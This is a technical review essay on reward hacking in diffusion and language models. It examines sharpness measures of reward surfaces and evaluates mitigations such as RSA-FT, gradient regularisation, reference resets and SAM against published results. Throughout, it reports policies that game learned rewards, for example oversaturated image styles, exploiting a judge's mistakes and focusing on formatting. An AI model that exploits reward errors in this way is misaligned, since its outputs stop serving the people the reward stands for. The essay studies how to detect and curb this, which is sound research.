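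The look of reward-hacked images depends on the reward. Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, while training on an object detector led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that generators trained on models of human preference collapsed to recurring styles, colours or templates. A KL penalty slowed this down, but generators with and without the penalty showed similar hacking at similar rewards. Adding a second kind of reward reduced and delayed the problem, though long enough training could still bring it back.

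Some hacks produce local faults, such as the duplicated limbs and distorted rackets that Hong and colleagues found, rather than changes in style. The reward can be flat even across these faults. The object detector gave equal scores to the sound and the faulty picture in 143 of their 202 test pairs, though people see a clear difference between the two.

### How to tell whether a style hack is flat

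A recurring style shows that an error covers many pictures, but not that the score changes slowly around each one. A glossy picture could also contain invisible pixel patterns that account for much of its score. Kim and Sim expect sharp rewards to lead a policy into "isolated non-preference regions", and this might still happen within a single style.

A style by itself would add very little to S1. Suppose that making a picture glossy changes each of its 786,432 pixel values by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises the score by 0.05. The total distance is 0.1 × √786,432, or about 89, so the score rises by an average of 0.0006 per unit of distance. At ρ = 0.01, the value Kim and Sim used in training, this slope would add only 0.000006 to S1.

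A direct test would take pairs of pictures for the same prompt in which people prefer the ordinary picture and the reward model prefers the glossy one, and measure how far each picture's score can fall within a distance ρ. Suppose the glossy picture leads by 0.05 and its score can fall by at most 0.001. Its flattened reward is still at least 0.049 above the ordinary picture's score, and flattening can't raise the ordinary picture's score. Training on the flattened reward would therefore keep the mistake. If the glossy picture's score could fall by more than 0.05, flattening might correct the ranking.

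The glossy pictures should come from a policy that has already hacked the reward, since ordinary test pictures may not contain the error. Larger drops for the glossy pictures than for ordinary ones at the same stage of training would support Kim and Sim. Equal or smaller drops would show that the hack is flat. Another check would be to score a series of increasingly glossy pictures, because a broad error should raise the score steadily and a narrow one should make it jump.

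For language models, the loophole experiment would be a good setting for the comparison of hacked and honest solutions suggested in the LessWrong discussion, because the experiment's true reward is known.

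## What the sharpness measures capture and where they mislead

To measure how far the score can fall near a given picture, researchers have to choose a radius, a scale for the scores and a way to measure distance between pictures. Each choice can change which pictures count as sharp. A policy's gradient norm can also mislead, since it can fall just because the policy's outputs have become similar.

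### Slope and curvature

A score can fall close to a picture because the surface slopes there or because it curves, as it does at the top of a peak. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes with distance. Let g be the gradient of the score and κ the downward curvature in its direction. A step of length ρ against the gradient then lowers the score by about

drop ≈ ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²κ

When ρ is small, ρ² is much smaller, so S1 is roughly ρ times the average gradient norm. With ρ = 0.1, a straight slope of 1 produces a drop of 0.1, while the worst drop from the top of a peak with curvature 10 is 0.05. By this measure, the slope is twice as sharp as the peak. With ρ = 0.01, the drops are 0.01 and 0.0005, so the slope is 20 times as sharp.

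*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows the same behavior in training losses. Close to a minimum, the worst rise in loss within a small radius depends on curvature, but elsewhere it depends mostly on slope. Averaging over random changes instead of taking the worst one cancels the rises and falls along a slope and leaves only curvature, so a steep, straight slope would count as perfectly flat.

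The difference matters for Kim and Sim's explanation, in which sharp rewards lead a policy into isolated regions that people dislike. That suggests narrow peaks, but S1 would be just as high if the pictures lay on long, straight slopes, which flattening wouldn't correct. Measuring S1 at two radii would help distinguish the two cases, because doubling the radius doubles the drop on a straight slope but quadruples it at the top of a rounded peak. Kim and Sim do not state which radius they used in their correlation test.

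The one-step formula is undefined at an exact peak because it divides by the length of the gradient, which is zero there. Programmers often add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid this, but the step then has zero length, so even the narrowest spike registers as flat.

Sampled pictures are rarely exactly at a peak, but the formula can also fail near one. Suppose a peak has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and a picture lies 0.05 from the top in the gentler direction. The gradient there lies along the gentler direction, so a step of 0.1 against the gradient lowers the reward by only 0.001. The largest drop within that distance is about 0.05, in the steeper direction.

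### The scale of the scores

Doubling every score doubles S1 without changing which of two outputs the reward model prefers. It does make the predictions more confident. A score difference of 1 gives a predicted preference of 73% for the higher-scoring output, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Differences in scale are common. Kim and Sim report an average HPSv2.1 score of 29.76 for the FLUX image generator before training, while Chen and colleagues report 0.310. The two groups used different prompts, but nearly all of the gap comes from multiplying the scores by 100, which would also multiply S1 by 100.

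A constant factor in S1 doesn't affect Kim and Sim's Pearson correlation, because all the S1 values came from one reward model. But the factor can differ between reward models, so comparing their S1 values would be meaningless unless the researchers first put the scores on a common scale.

A classifier produces one number per category, and Andriushchenko and colleagues divide these numbers by their standard deviation, a remedy from earlier work. A reward model produces only one number per output, so the scale has to come from somewhere else.

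| Normalisation | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Divide S1 by the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of outputs | Good reward models would all spread their scores equally widely over that set |
| Divide S1 by the factor that makes Bradley-Terry predictions fit new human choices best | The factor that suits ordinary pairs also suits near-copies |
| Replace each score with its rank in a fixed set of outputs | The outputs being tested score within the range of that set |
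| Divide each drop by the score itself | A score of zero means the same thing in every reward model |

The second option has the clearest meaning, because a drop in score then corresponds to a change in predicted human preference. A drop of 0.05 would change a predicted preference from 50% to 51.2%. Ranks work badly for optimised policies, whose outputs may score above everything in the reference set and could fall a long way without changing rank. Dividing by the score doesn't work when scores are negative, and ImageReward gave Stable Diffusion's original pictures an average of −0.147 on one set of prompts.

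The reference set must also stay the same throughout training. If researchers used the policy's current outputs and their standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.25, normalised S1 would quadruple even though the surface had not changed.

### The distance between outputs

S1 uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, turning a 6-by-6 block of black pixels white moves a 512-by-512 picture by about 10.4, and so does changing every value by 3 of its 256 brightness levels. The first change could put a white square in someone's pupil, while the second would be almost impossible to see.

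*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) mentions another mismatch: shifting a picture by one to four pixels can move it a long way in Euclidean distance. If neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05, a one-pixel shift moves the picture by about 44, more than four times as far as the white square does.

The radius can also be extremely small. If Kim and Sim measured S1 at 0.01, the radius they used in training, a change spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by about 0.00001, or about 1/350 of a brightness level. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase that change. S1 would still measure how steep the surface is at the picture, but not whether the slope continues far enough for a policy to gain much from it.

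Even the ranking of pictures by sharpness depends on how the pictures are encoded. Dinh and colleagues point out that any reversible conversion of a network's inputs can change the size of its gradient. Suppose the score has a slope of 2 with respect to brightness for a dark picture with brightness 0.04, and a slope of 1 for a bright picture with brightness 0.81, so the dark picture is sharper. If the file stores the square root of brightness instead, the pictures and their scores stay the same, but the slopes become 0.8 and 1.8, and the bright picture is sharper.

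A distance based on what people can see would avoid much of this. For example, two pictures could count as one unit apart if people can only just tell them apart. Kim and Sim's definition of a flattened reward allows any distance, and one of the two they use comes from the generator. Under that distance, two pictures are close if a small change to the generator's parameters turns one into the other. This leaves out pixel patterns that the generator can't produce and so can't exploit. But the distance changes with the generator, which makes it a poor basis for comparing reward models.

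Text has no agreed measure of distance, so researchers could instead score several rewrites with the same meaning and record the largest drop from the original's score. That drop would tend to grow with the number of rewrites. If the rewrites' scores followed a bell curve centered on the original's score, with a standard deviation of 1, the largest drop would average about 1.5 among 10 rewrites and 2.5 among 100.

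### Why a policy's gradient norm can fall

For one prompt, the gradient of a policy's average score is the average, over its outputs, of

(score − average score) × gradient of the output's log-probability

The policy gradient is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the reward model's score times the gradient of the output's log-probability. Its norm can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square norm of the log-probability gradients. Both of these usually shrink as a policy settles on one kind of output, so a small gradient norm doesn't necessarily mean the reward surface is flat.

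Suppose a policy writes summaries in either a plain style or a showy one. The reward model gives every plain summary a reward of 0 and every showy one a reward of 3, but people prefer a showy summary to a plain one only 40% of the time. They have no preference between two summaries in the same style. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing the showy style.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
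|---|---|---|
| Share of showy summaries | 50% | 95% |
| Average score | 1.50 | 2.85 |
| Reward variance | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Gradient norm | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own pairs | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Chance that a person prefers the policy's summary to a plain one | 45% | 40.5% |

The gradient norm and the loss both fall while the policy gets worse. The reward model is as wrong about the two styles as before, but the policy now produces fewer pairs that expose the mistake. Using the excess loss instead doesn't help, because it also falls, from 0.59 to 0.11.

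Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient norm and the Bradley-Terry loss fell together between reference resets. Resets raised the gold score in their experiments, so those policies didn't fail in the way this example does. But a loss of variety could still explain part of the pattern. Their theory rules this out by assuming that the policy's random spread is fixed, but a language model's spread can shrink during training. They plotted the gradient norm against the reward, policy sharpness and the loss, but not against reward variance or the diversity of the summaries.

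The measure of policy sharpness is inconclusive because it uses only 32 random changes to the parameters, while the theory concerns the worst possible change. In a model with a billion parameters, a random change is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. On a constant slope, the largest fall among 32 such changes would be about 1/15,000 of the fall from an equally long step directly downhill.

Sampling error can also look like sharpness. Suppose each average comes from a fresh sample of 1,000 summaries whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. Even on a flat surface, the largest apparent fall among 32 averages would be about 0.065. If the standard deviation dropped to 0.5, the apparent sharpness would halve. Policy sharpness could then fall along with the gradient norm just because the scores had become less varied.

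Several controls could separate these explanations:

- Compare late outputs with early ones. In the example, the loss on such pairs stays at 1.27, which shows that the reward model's mistake is still there.
- Sample the late policy at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, until its outputs are as varied as the early ones. If the reward variance returns to its earlier level, the surface hadn't become flatter.
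- Train another policy to produce less varied outputs without gradient regularisation. If its loss falls by as much, flatness isn't needed to explain the fall.

Adjusting for reward variance alone would overcorrect. A flatter reward surface also lowers the variance, so the adjustment would remove the effect the researchers want to detect. The comparison has to hold the variety of the outputs fixed and let their scores vary.

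### The older dispute over flat minima

Since the 1990s, researchers have disagreed about whether a flat minimum of the training loss helps a network do well on new data. Dinh and colleagues objected that in many networks, one can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output.

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁ × w₂ × x for a positive input x. It should output 1 when x is 1, and the loss is the squared error. Weights of 1 and 1 give a loss of zero, and so do weights of 10 and 0.1. The largest curvature of the loss is 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second, although the two networks behave identically. Dinh and colleagues prove that almost any minimum in such networks has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp.

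This objection doesn't apply to S1, which depends only on the pictures and their scores, but it does apply to a policy's gradient norm. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, allow the same rescaling between their query and key weights, which together determine how strongly each word draws on others. Suppose the gradient has a length of 3 for the query weights and 4 for the key weights, for a total norm of 5. Multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 changes the lengths to 0.3 and 40, so the norm rises to about 40 even though the model still writes exactly the same text. Such a large rescaling is unlikely within one training run, so comparing checkpoints from the same run is safer than comparing separately trained models.

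#### Weak and reversed correlations

Defenders of flatness answered Dinh and colleagues with adaptive sharpness, which allows larger changes to larger weights and so is unaffected by this kind of weight rescaling. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether it predicts errors on new data. They used a rank correlation, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order by sharpness and error minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

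For 56 image classifiers with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. For 50 versions of BERT, a language model, the correlation was never above 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Among 72 image classifiers based on CLIP, the flatter ones tended to make more errors on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

Sharpness often reflected the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and higher rates generally gave flatter networks. Higher rates can help a network trained from scratch, but they can damage the useful features of a pretrained network such as CLIP. In another test, with 200 CIFAR-10 networks, sharpness correlated strongly with error among networks trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Across all 200, the correlation was only 0.30 with one version of the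 measure and −0.36 with another.

These results concern the loss over parameters, so they don't show that S1 fails. But they show how much a correlation can depend on the models compared, and Kim and Sim's comes from a single run. Repeating the run with different learning rates and training methods would show whether S1 predicts preference in general or only reflects how far training has progressed in a particular run.

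Scaling up a reward model's scores can lead to a flatter training minimum but a steeper reward surface. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs lowers both its loss and the sharpness of that loss. The same can happen in a reward model with pairs that it already ranks correctly. If all the scores double and the difference between two of them grows from 2 to 4, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair falls from 0.127 to 0.018, and the magnitude of its slope with respect to the difference falls from 0.119 to 0.018. But S1 doubles along with the scores.

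#### When sharper is better

No single measure of sharpness suits every task. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a network that multiplies each input by a number and adds the results. With a suitable adjustment for scale, average-case sharpness equals the sum of those numbers' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A network with the numbers 1, 0, 0 and 0 is therefore flatter on average than one with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but sharper in the worst case. Which network predicts better depends on whether one input matters or all four do.

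Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness partly reflects how fine a distinction a network has to make. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together in steps, with 100 networks at each step. They used two sharpness measures that resist the rescaling Dinh and colleagues described. Every network classified all the test points correctly, yet sharpness rose as the gap narrowed.

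Among larger networks trained on photographs, those trained with standard techniques against overfitting, including SAM, were often both sharper and more accurate on new pictures than those trained without them. Among networks trained without these techniques, the flatter ones tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, but this was not true of networks trained with both SAM and data augmentation.

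This lesson applies fairly directly to reward models, because they also have to separate similar outputs that deserve different scores. Low average sharpness could mean that a reward model correctly ignores invisible changes, or that it misses important ones, as in the Schrödinger's cat example.

A method that aims for flatness can also work for other reasons. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found cases in two-layer networks where some of the flattest solutions do badly on new data, yet algorithms that minimise sharpness still find ones that do well. If RSA-FT or gradient regularisation improves a policy's outputs, that alone won't show that flatness was the reason.

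Flatness may be desirable in some directions and harmful in others. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) combines a scientific model, such as the equation of a pendulum, with a neural network that corrects its errors. The method looks for a loss that is flat only with respect to the network's parameters. If the loss were also flat with respect to the pendulum's frequency, many frequencies would fit the data equally well, and nobody could tell which was right.

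A reward surface should likewise be flat along changes people can't see and steep along changes they care about, such as a sixth finger. S1 uses the steepest direction at each picture, whichever kind of change that is. Measuring the two kinds separately would require people to judge which changes are visible and which matter, but it would come closer to testing whether the steepness is a mistake.

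## Whether training on a flattened reward gives people better outputs

If steep places on the reward surface mislead a policy, training on a flattened reward should produce outputs that people like more. Kim and Sim tested this with RSA-FT on four image generators, and Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularisation and reference resets on language models. Most of the results favour the flatter method, but nearly all the preference judgements came from other models, and the only human study had 17 participants.

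### How RSA-FT changes an update

Kim and Sim train the generator on a lower score from nearby instead of the picture's own score:

1. The generator makes a picture from random noise and a prompt, and the reward model scores it.
2. The software computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and prepares a shift of length 0.01 in the opposite direction.
3. It computes the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters and moves them a distance of 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score.
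4. The altered generator makes the picture again. The software adds the pixel shift, and the reward model scores the result.
5. The software computes the gradient of this new score and applies it to the original parameters.

The toy drawing of a hill and a spike shows the purpose of the pixel shift. At x = 7.95, partway up the spike, the slope is 50 and pulls the policy towards the top. A step of 0.1 against the gradient leads to x = 7.85, where the slope is zero, so the pull disappears. At x = 2, on the side of the hill, the same step leads to x = 1.9, where the slope is still 2. Training on the shifted score therefore still moves the policy up the hill, but not up the spike.

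A step of 0.01 would not leave the spike, so the method works only if the radius is comparable to the width of the errors. A pixel shift of 0.01 is far too small to see in a picture, so it can remove only extremely narrow errors. The parameter shift may change the picture much more.

### Results on four generators

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four existing training methods, which differ in how they pass the reward gradient back through the denoising steps. DRaFT uses only the last step. AlignProp uses a random number of final steps, up to all of them. ReFL estimates the finished picture from a partly denoised one, and DRTune does the same but computes gradients at a tenth of the steps. All four used HPSv2 as the training reward, so PickScore and ImageReward are the held-out scores. The table shows average scores on the HPD prompts, without and with RSA-FT.

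| Generator and method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5**, original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |
| **SDXL**, original | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
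| ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
| DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3**, original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
| DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |

RSA-FT raised every score. On FLUX, the fourth generator, it added 0.16 points to HPSv2.1 with ReFL and 0.26 with DRTune, and it raised both held-out scores slightly. The gains persisted when training combined HPSv2 with PickScore, or with PickScore and a model of aesthetic appeal. ImageReward, the only held-out score in those runs, rose by between 0.010 and 0.076.

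Some of the published figures conflict. For DRTune with RSA-FT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main results table gives an ImageReward score of 1.452, while the text and the ablation table give 0.903. The CVPR version has the same conflict. The lower figure is much more plausible, because 1.452 would exceed all the larger generators' scores. The main table also gives 0.903 for ReFL, while the ablation table gives 0.932, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong row. For Stable Diffusion 3, most of the printed gains repeat those for SDXL and don't match the scores beside them. With ReFL, for example, the printed gain in HPSv2.1 is 1.45, but the scores differ by only 0.21.

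Kim and Sim report one number per setting and no measure of variation between runs. Some of the smaller gains, such as 0.01 in PickScore, could easily be due to chance.

### Less hacking or better optimisation?

AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score rose by 7.09 points, far more than any other method's. But the generator was trained on HPSv2, so a higher score shows only that training achieved its objective better. Ordinary AlignProp had raised the score by 1.36 points from the original generator, while ReFL and DRTune had raised it by more than 11. The ordinary run therefore looks more under-optimised than over-optimised, although its PickScore did fall by 0.34.

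A method that only stopped a policy from exploiting errors would normally lower the training score. RSA-FT raised the score in every setting, so it must also have helped optimisation. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, because the algorithm makes each picture twice, roughly doubling the work per update. Kim and Sim held the number of updates fixed and didn't tune the settings of the existing methods.

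Better optimisation doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement, though. When a policy hacks a reward, each further point of training score tends to bring less improvement in held-out scores. With RSA-FT, the generators gained more on HPSv2.1 and usually gained more PickScore for each point of HPSv2.1. On SDXL, ReFL gained 0.04 points of PickScore per point of HPSv2.1 without RSA-FT and 0.14 with it. On Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary training lowered PickScore slightly, while training with RSA-FT left it at its starting level. The exceptions were DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX, where the ratio fell slightly.

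A fairer test would compare the held-out scores of checkpoints that have the same score on HPSv2.1, the training reward. If RSA-FT curbs reward hacking, its images should score higher on PickScore, and people should prefer them.

RSA-FT might also help by keeping the generator close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. Kim and Sim measured how far the pictures had moved from the original generator's with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures. Adding RSA-FT reduced this distance from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but increased it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune, so staying close can't explain the DRTune gains. The distances are uncertain, because ordinary ReFL is closer to the original than ordinary DRTune by FID but about seven times as far from it by KID, a related measure.

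#### Other explanations of hacking in image generators

*Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes reward hacking in diffusion models to applying the same reward across successive denoising steps, which lets shortcuts build up. AlignProp's poor result fits this explanation, since it often passes the gradient through many steps. DRaFT fits less well, because it passes the gradient through only one step and Kim and Sim still observed mild reward hacking with it.

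*GARDO* reduces hacking without measuring steepness. It scores each picture's uncertainty as the share of the batch the picture beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two other reward models. A picture that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 50% and 40% on the others gets an uncertainty of 0.45. *GARDO* applies a KL penalty only to the most uncertain pictures, about 10% of each batch.

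Researchers could check these two approaches against each other. If steepness causes the errors, the pictures that GARDO flags should have larger worst-case drops in score than other pictures for the same prompts.

### Which perturbation does the work

Kim and Sim also tried the pixel shift and the parameter shift separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each cell gives HPSv2.1 and then PickScore.

| Method | Neither | Pixels only | Parameters only | Both |
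|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 26.87 / 20.67 | 27.30 / 20.82 | 27.83 / 20.78 | 28.28 / 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 / 20.35 | 30.98 / 21.22 | 31.56 / 21.43 | 32.02 / 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 / 21.96 | 35.67 / 22.01 | 35.77 / 22.01 | 35.81 / 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 / 21.91 | 35.09 / 21.83 | 34.81 / 21.83 | 35.57 / 21.92 |

(AlignProp's starting scores differ slightly from those in the main results.)

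With DRTune, the parameter shift alone slightly lowered both scores in the table, and the pixel shift alone lowered PickScore, contrary to the paper's conclusion that each shift consistently improves every score. With AlignProp, either shift alone produced at least 85% of the HPSv2.1 gain from using both. Two quite different perturbations therefore had nearly the same effect, perhaps because both stabilised a run that was going badly.

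A separate test on Stable Diffusion 3 with DRTune casts doubt on the benefit of combining the parameter shift with the rest of the method. The shift alone scored 32.01 on HPSv2.1 and 22.48 on PickScore, compared with 31.86 and 22.41 for the full method. ImageReward scores were almost the same, at 1.207 and 1.212.

Kim and Sim varied the size of the pixel shift in the same setting. The HPSv2.1 score was 31.29 at a radius of 0.001, 31.50 at 0.01 and 31.20 at 0.1, compared with 31.31 for ordinary training. They interpret these small differences to mean that the method is not sensitive to its settings. However, on a smoothly curving surface, a shift 100 times as long changes the gradient about 100 times as much. Since the scores barely changed, flattening over pixels may have done very little here. They also chose the best radius using the same HPD test prompts on which they reported results.

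### What people preferred

The 17 participants compared pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, each trained by ReFL or DRTune, with and without RSA-FT. Across these four combinations of model and training method, they preferred the RSA-FT pictures in 57% to 65% of comparisons for visual quality, and in 57% to 68% for how well the picture matched its prompt.

Those preferences are somewhat stronger than the PickScore gains in these four settings would predict, which is only 51% to 60% by the Bradley-Terry formula. If the human preferences are accurate, PickScore understates how much RSA-FT improves the pictures.

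But the study is small, and Kim and Sim call it "not statistically powered for definitive conclusions". They don't give the number of comparisons. If each person had given one overall verdict, chance would produce a split of at least 11 to 6 in favour of RSA-FT about one time in six. All eight results favour RSA-FT, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent because they come from the same people.

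The study also left out AlignProp and DRaFT, the methods that Kim and Sim give as examples of reward hacking. Participants didn't compare the trained generators with the original ones either, so the results show that RSA-FT improved on ordinary training, but not that ordinary training had made the pictures worse.

### Language models

#### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues compared how well policies summarise Reddit posts. The gold model that had labelled the training pairs was also used to evaluate the results. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this model rated the policy's summary above a reference summary. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

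| Policy | Before training | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | DPO | DPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

When training used a reward model, resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points in three settings but made no real difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B. With DPO, resets had little effect on any policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no reward model, and so no sharp reward peaks for resets to avoid.

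#### Gradient regularisation

The next test used general instructions from AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 Nano did both the labelling and the judging, so the win rates against reference answers measure agreement with one language model. All the policies come from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Size | Before training | No protection | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
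| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but it beat the KL penalty by less than 2 points for the two smaller policies. Resets did worse than the KL penalty alone for the two larger policies.

For the 1.5B policy, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, training a new starting policy and reward model each time. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty on all three seeds, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Resets beat gradient regularisation on one seed, 42.4% to 40.2%. That seed had the most accurate reward model, and the researchers suggest that gradient regularisation helps most when the reward model is weak. This fits their theory, but three seeds are too few to establish it. Win rates varied by more than 10 points between seeds, far more than between these methods.

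Each run in this test was also stopped early, based on its win rate during training. The test therefore compares the methods at good points in their runs, and doesn't show how badly each would have hacked the reward in longer training.

### Gains without a reward model to exploit

*Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) reports that flatness helps even when there is no learned reward, which suggests that it does more than keep a learned reward accurate. The researchers added SAM to GRPO and two related algorithms, and trained on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. An earlier method, *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), had brought sharpness into GRPO.

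The table shows how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of 256 attempts was correct, averaged over five sets of problems and three random seeds for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Algorithm | One attempt, without → with SAM | 256 attempts, without → with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.6 → 15.2 | 64.8 → 67.3 |
| DAPO | 16.3 → 16.3 | 65.2 → 68.6 |
| CISPO | 15.7 → 15.6 | 65.5 → 68.5 |

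SAM didn't improve the average single answer, but it helped the policy solve more problems when given many attempts. The trade-off was larger on programming tasks, where success on one attempt fell from 56.7% to 54.5% and success within 256 attempts rose from 85.6% to 89.6%.

The explanation in *Flat-RLVR* is that ordinary training concentrates on solutions that are already likely. Suppose a policy finds one correct solution 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training changes these to 60% and 1%, the policy is right more often but has almost lost the rarer method. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities grows from 2.3 to 4.1 in this example. In the paper's experiments, this measure grew less with SAM. Adding random noise to the parameters also raised the loss much less after training with SAM (0.06 vs. 0.44), so the optimum was flatter. The method includes other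 changes, such as a radius that depends on the difficulty of the problem, so the improvement may not come from SAM alone.

Preserving rare solutions could also help a policy that trains on a learned reward, even if the reward is no more accurate. Results from Ackermann and colleagues are consistent with this. They used a rule-based reward on MATH, a set of competition problems, and overall accuracy reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without. On the hardest group of problems, accuracy reached 16.2% with regularisation. Without it, accuracy peaked early at 15.2% and then fell to 14.3%. They describe the focus on easy problems as a kind of reward hacking, but it can happen even when every answer is judged correctly.

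#### SAM with direct preference optimisation

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* gives a different reason for using SAM. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, but can still make the preferred answer less likely, which the researchers call the squeezing effect.

Suppose a policy gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, the preferred answer 20% and the rejected answer 10%. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, a gradient step of size 1, using only the part of the update that pushes down the rejected answer, changes the three scores by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9. The probabilities become 83%, 14% and 2%. The preferred answer becomes less likely along with the rejected one, and the probability they lose goes to the answer that was already most likely. The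 researchers show that SAM weakens this effect when the sign of the perturbation is chosen suitably.

Their version, logits-SAM, perturbs only the policy's output layer and adds 2% to 3% to training time. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and GPT-5-mini as the judge, it raised DPO's win rate against human-preferred answers from 56.4% to 60.5% on a dialogue dataset and from 34.8% to 36.6% on summaries of Reddit posts. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it raised DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by GPT-4.1, from 19.0% to 23.1%. But when the perturbation radius was 100 times the best value, the dialogue policy's win rate against its starting model was lower than with plain DPO.

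The gains from logits-SAM seem to conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' explanation of why resets do little for DPO. If DPO has no sharp reward peaks to avoid, a method for finding flat regions should help little. But logits-SAM may work mainly by reducing the squeezing effect. It also lowered the loss on comparisons held out from training, so the policy may have learned more general preferences from the same data.

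#### The same problems with two kinds of reward

The GSM8K experiments, on school mathematics problems, come closest to separating general improvements in training from protection against reward errors. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies on the same problems with two rewards. One came from rules that checked the answer, and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and scored the policy's response from 1 to 5. The table reports accuracy against the known answers, so the comparison doesn't rely on a model to judge the outputs.

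| Policy | Reward | No protection | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Rules | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5B | Model as judge | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B | Rules | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 1.5B | Model as judge | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the model as judge, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 16.8 points for the smaller policy and 12.3 for the larger. When rules supplied the reward, it still won by 12.0 and 3.3 points, so most of its advantage for the smaller policy may have nothing to do with a judge's mistakes. The KL penalty seems to have held that policy back, since under the rules it did worse with the penalty than with no protection.

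The comparison with unprotected training gives much stronger evidence that gradient regularisation protects against hacking. Gradient regularisation added only 4.1 and 2.8 points when rules set the reward, but 20.3 and 65.9 when a model judged the outputs. A general improvement in training would be unlikely to help so much more with the judge's exploitable reward. In Deng and colleagues' loophole experiment, however, the method only delayed the hack.

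The two rewards don't separate the explanations perfectly. The rules gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting, and the unprotected policy focused too much on formatting. Ackermann and colleagues also didn't tune the KL penalty's strength for these problems, and they used a higher learning rate with gradient regularisation. The judge was a general-purpose language model, not a reward model trained on human choices.

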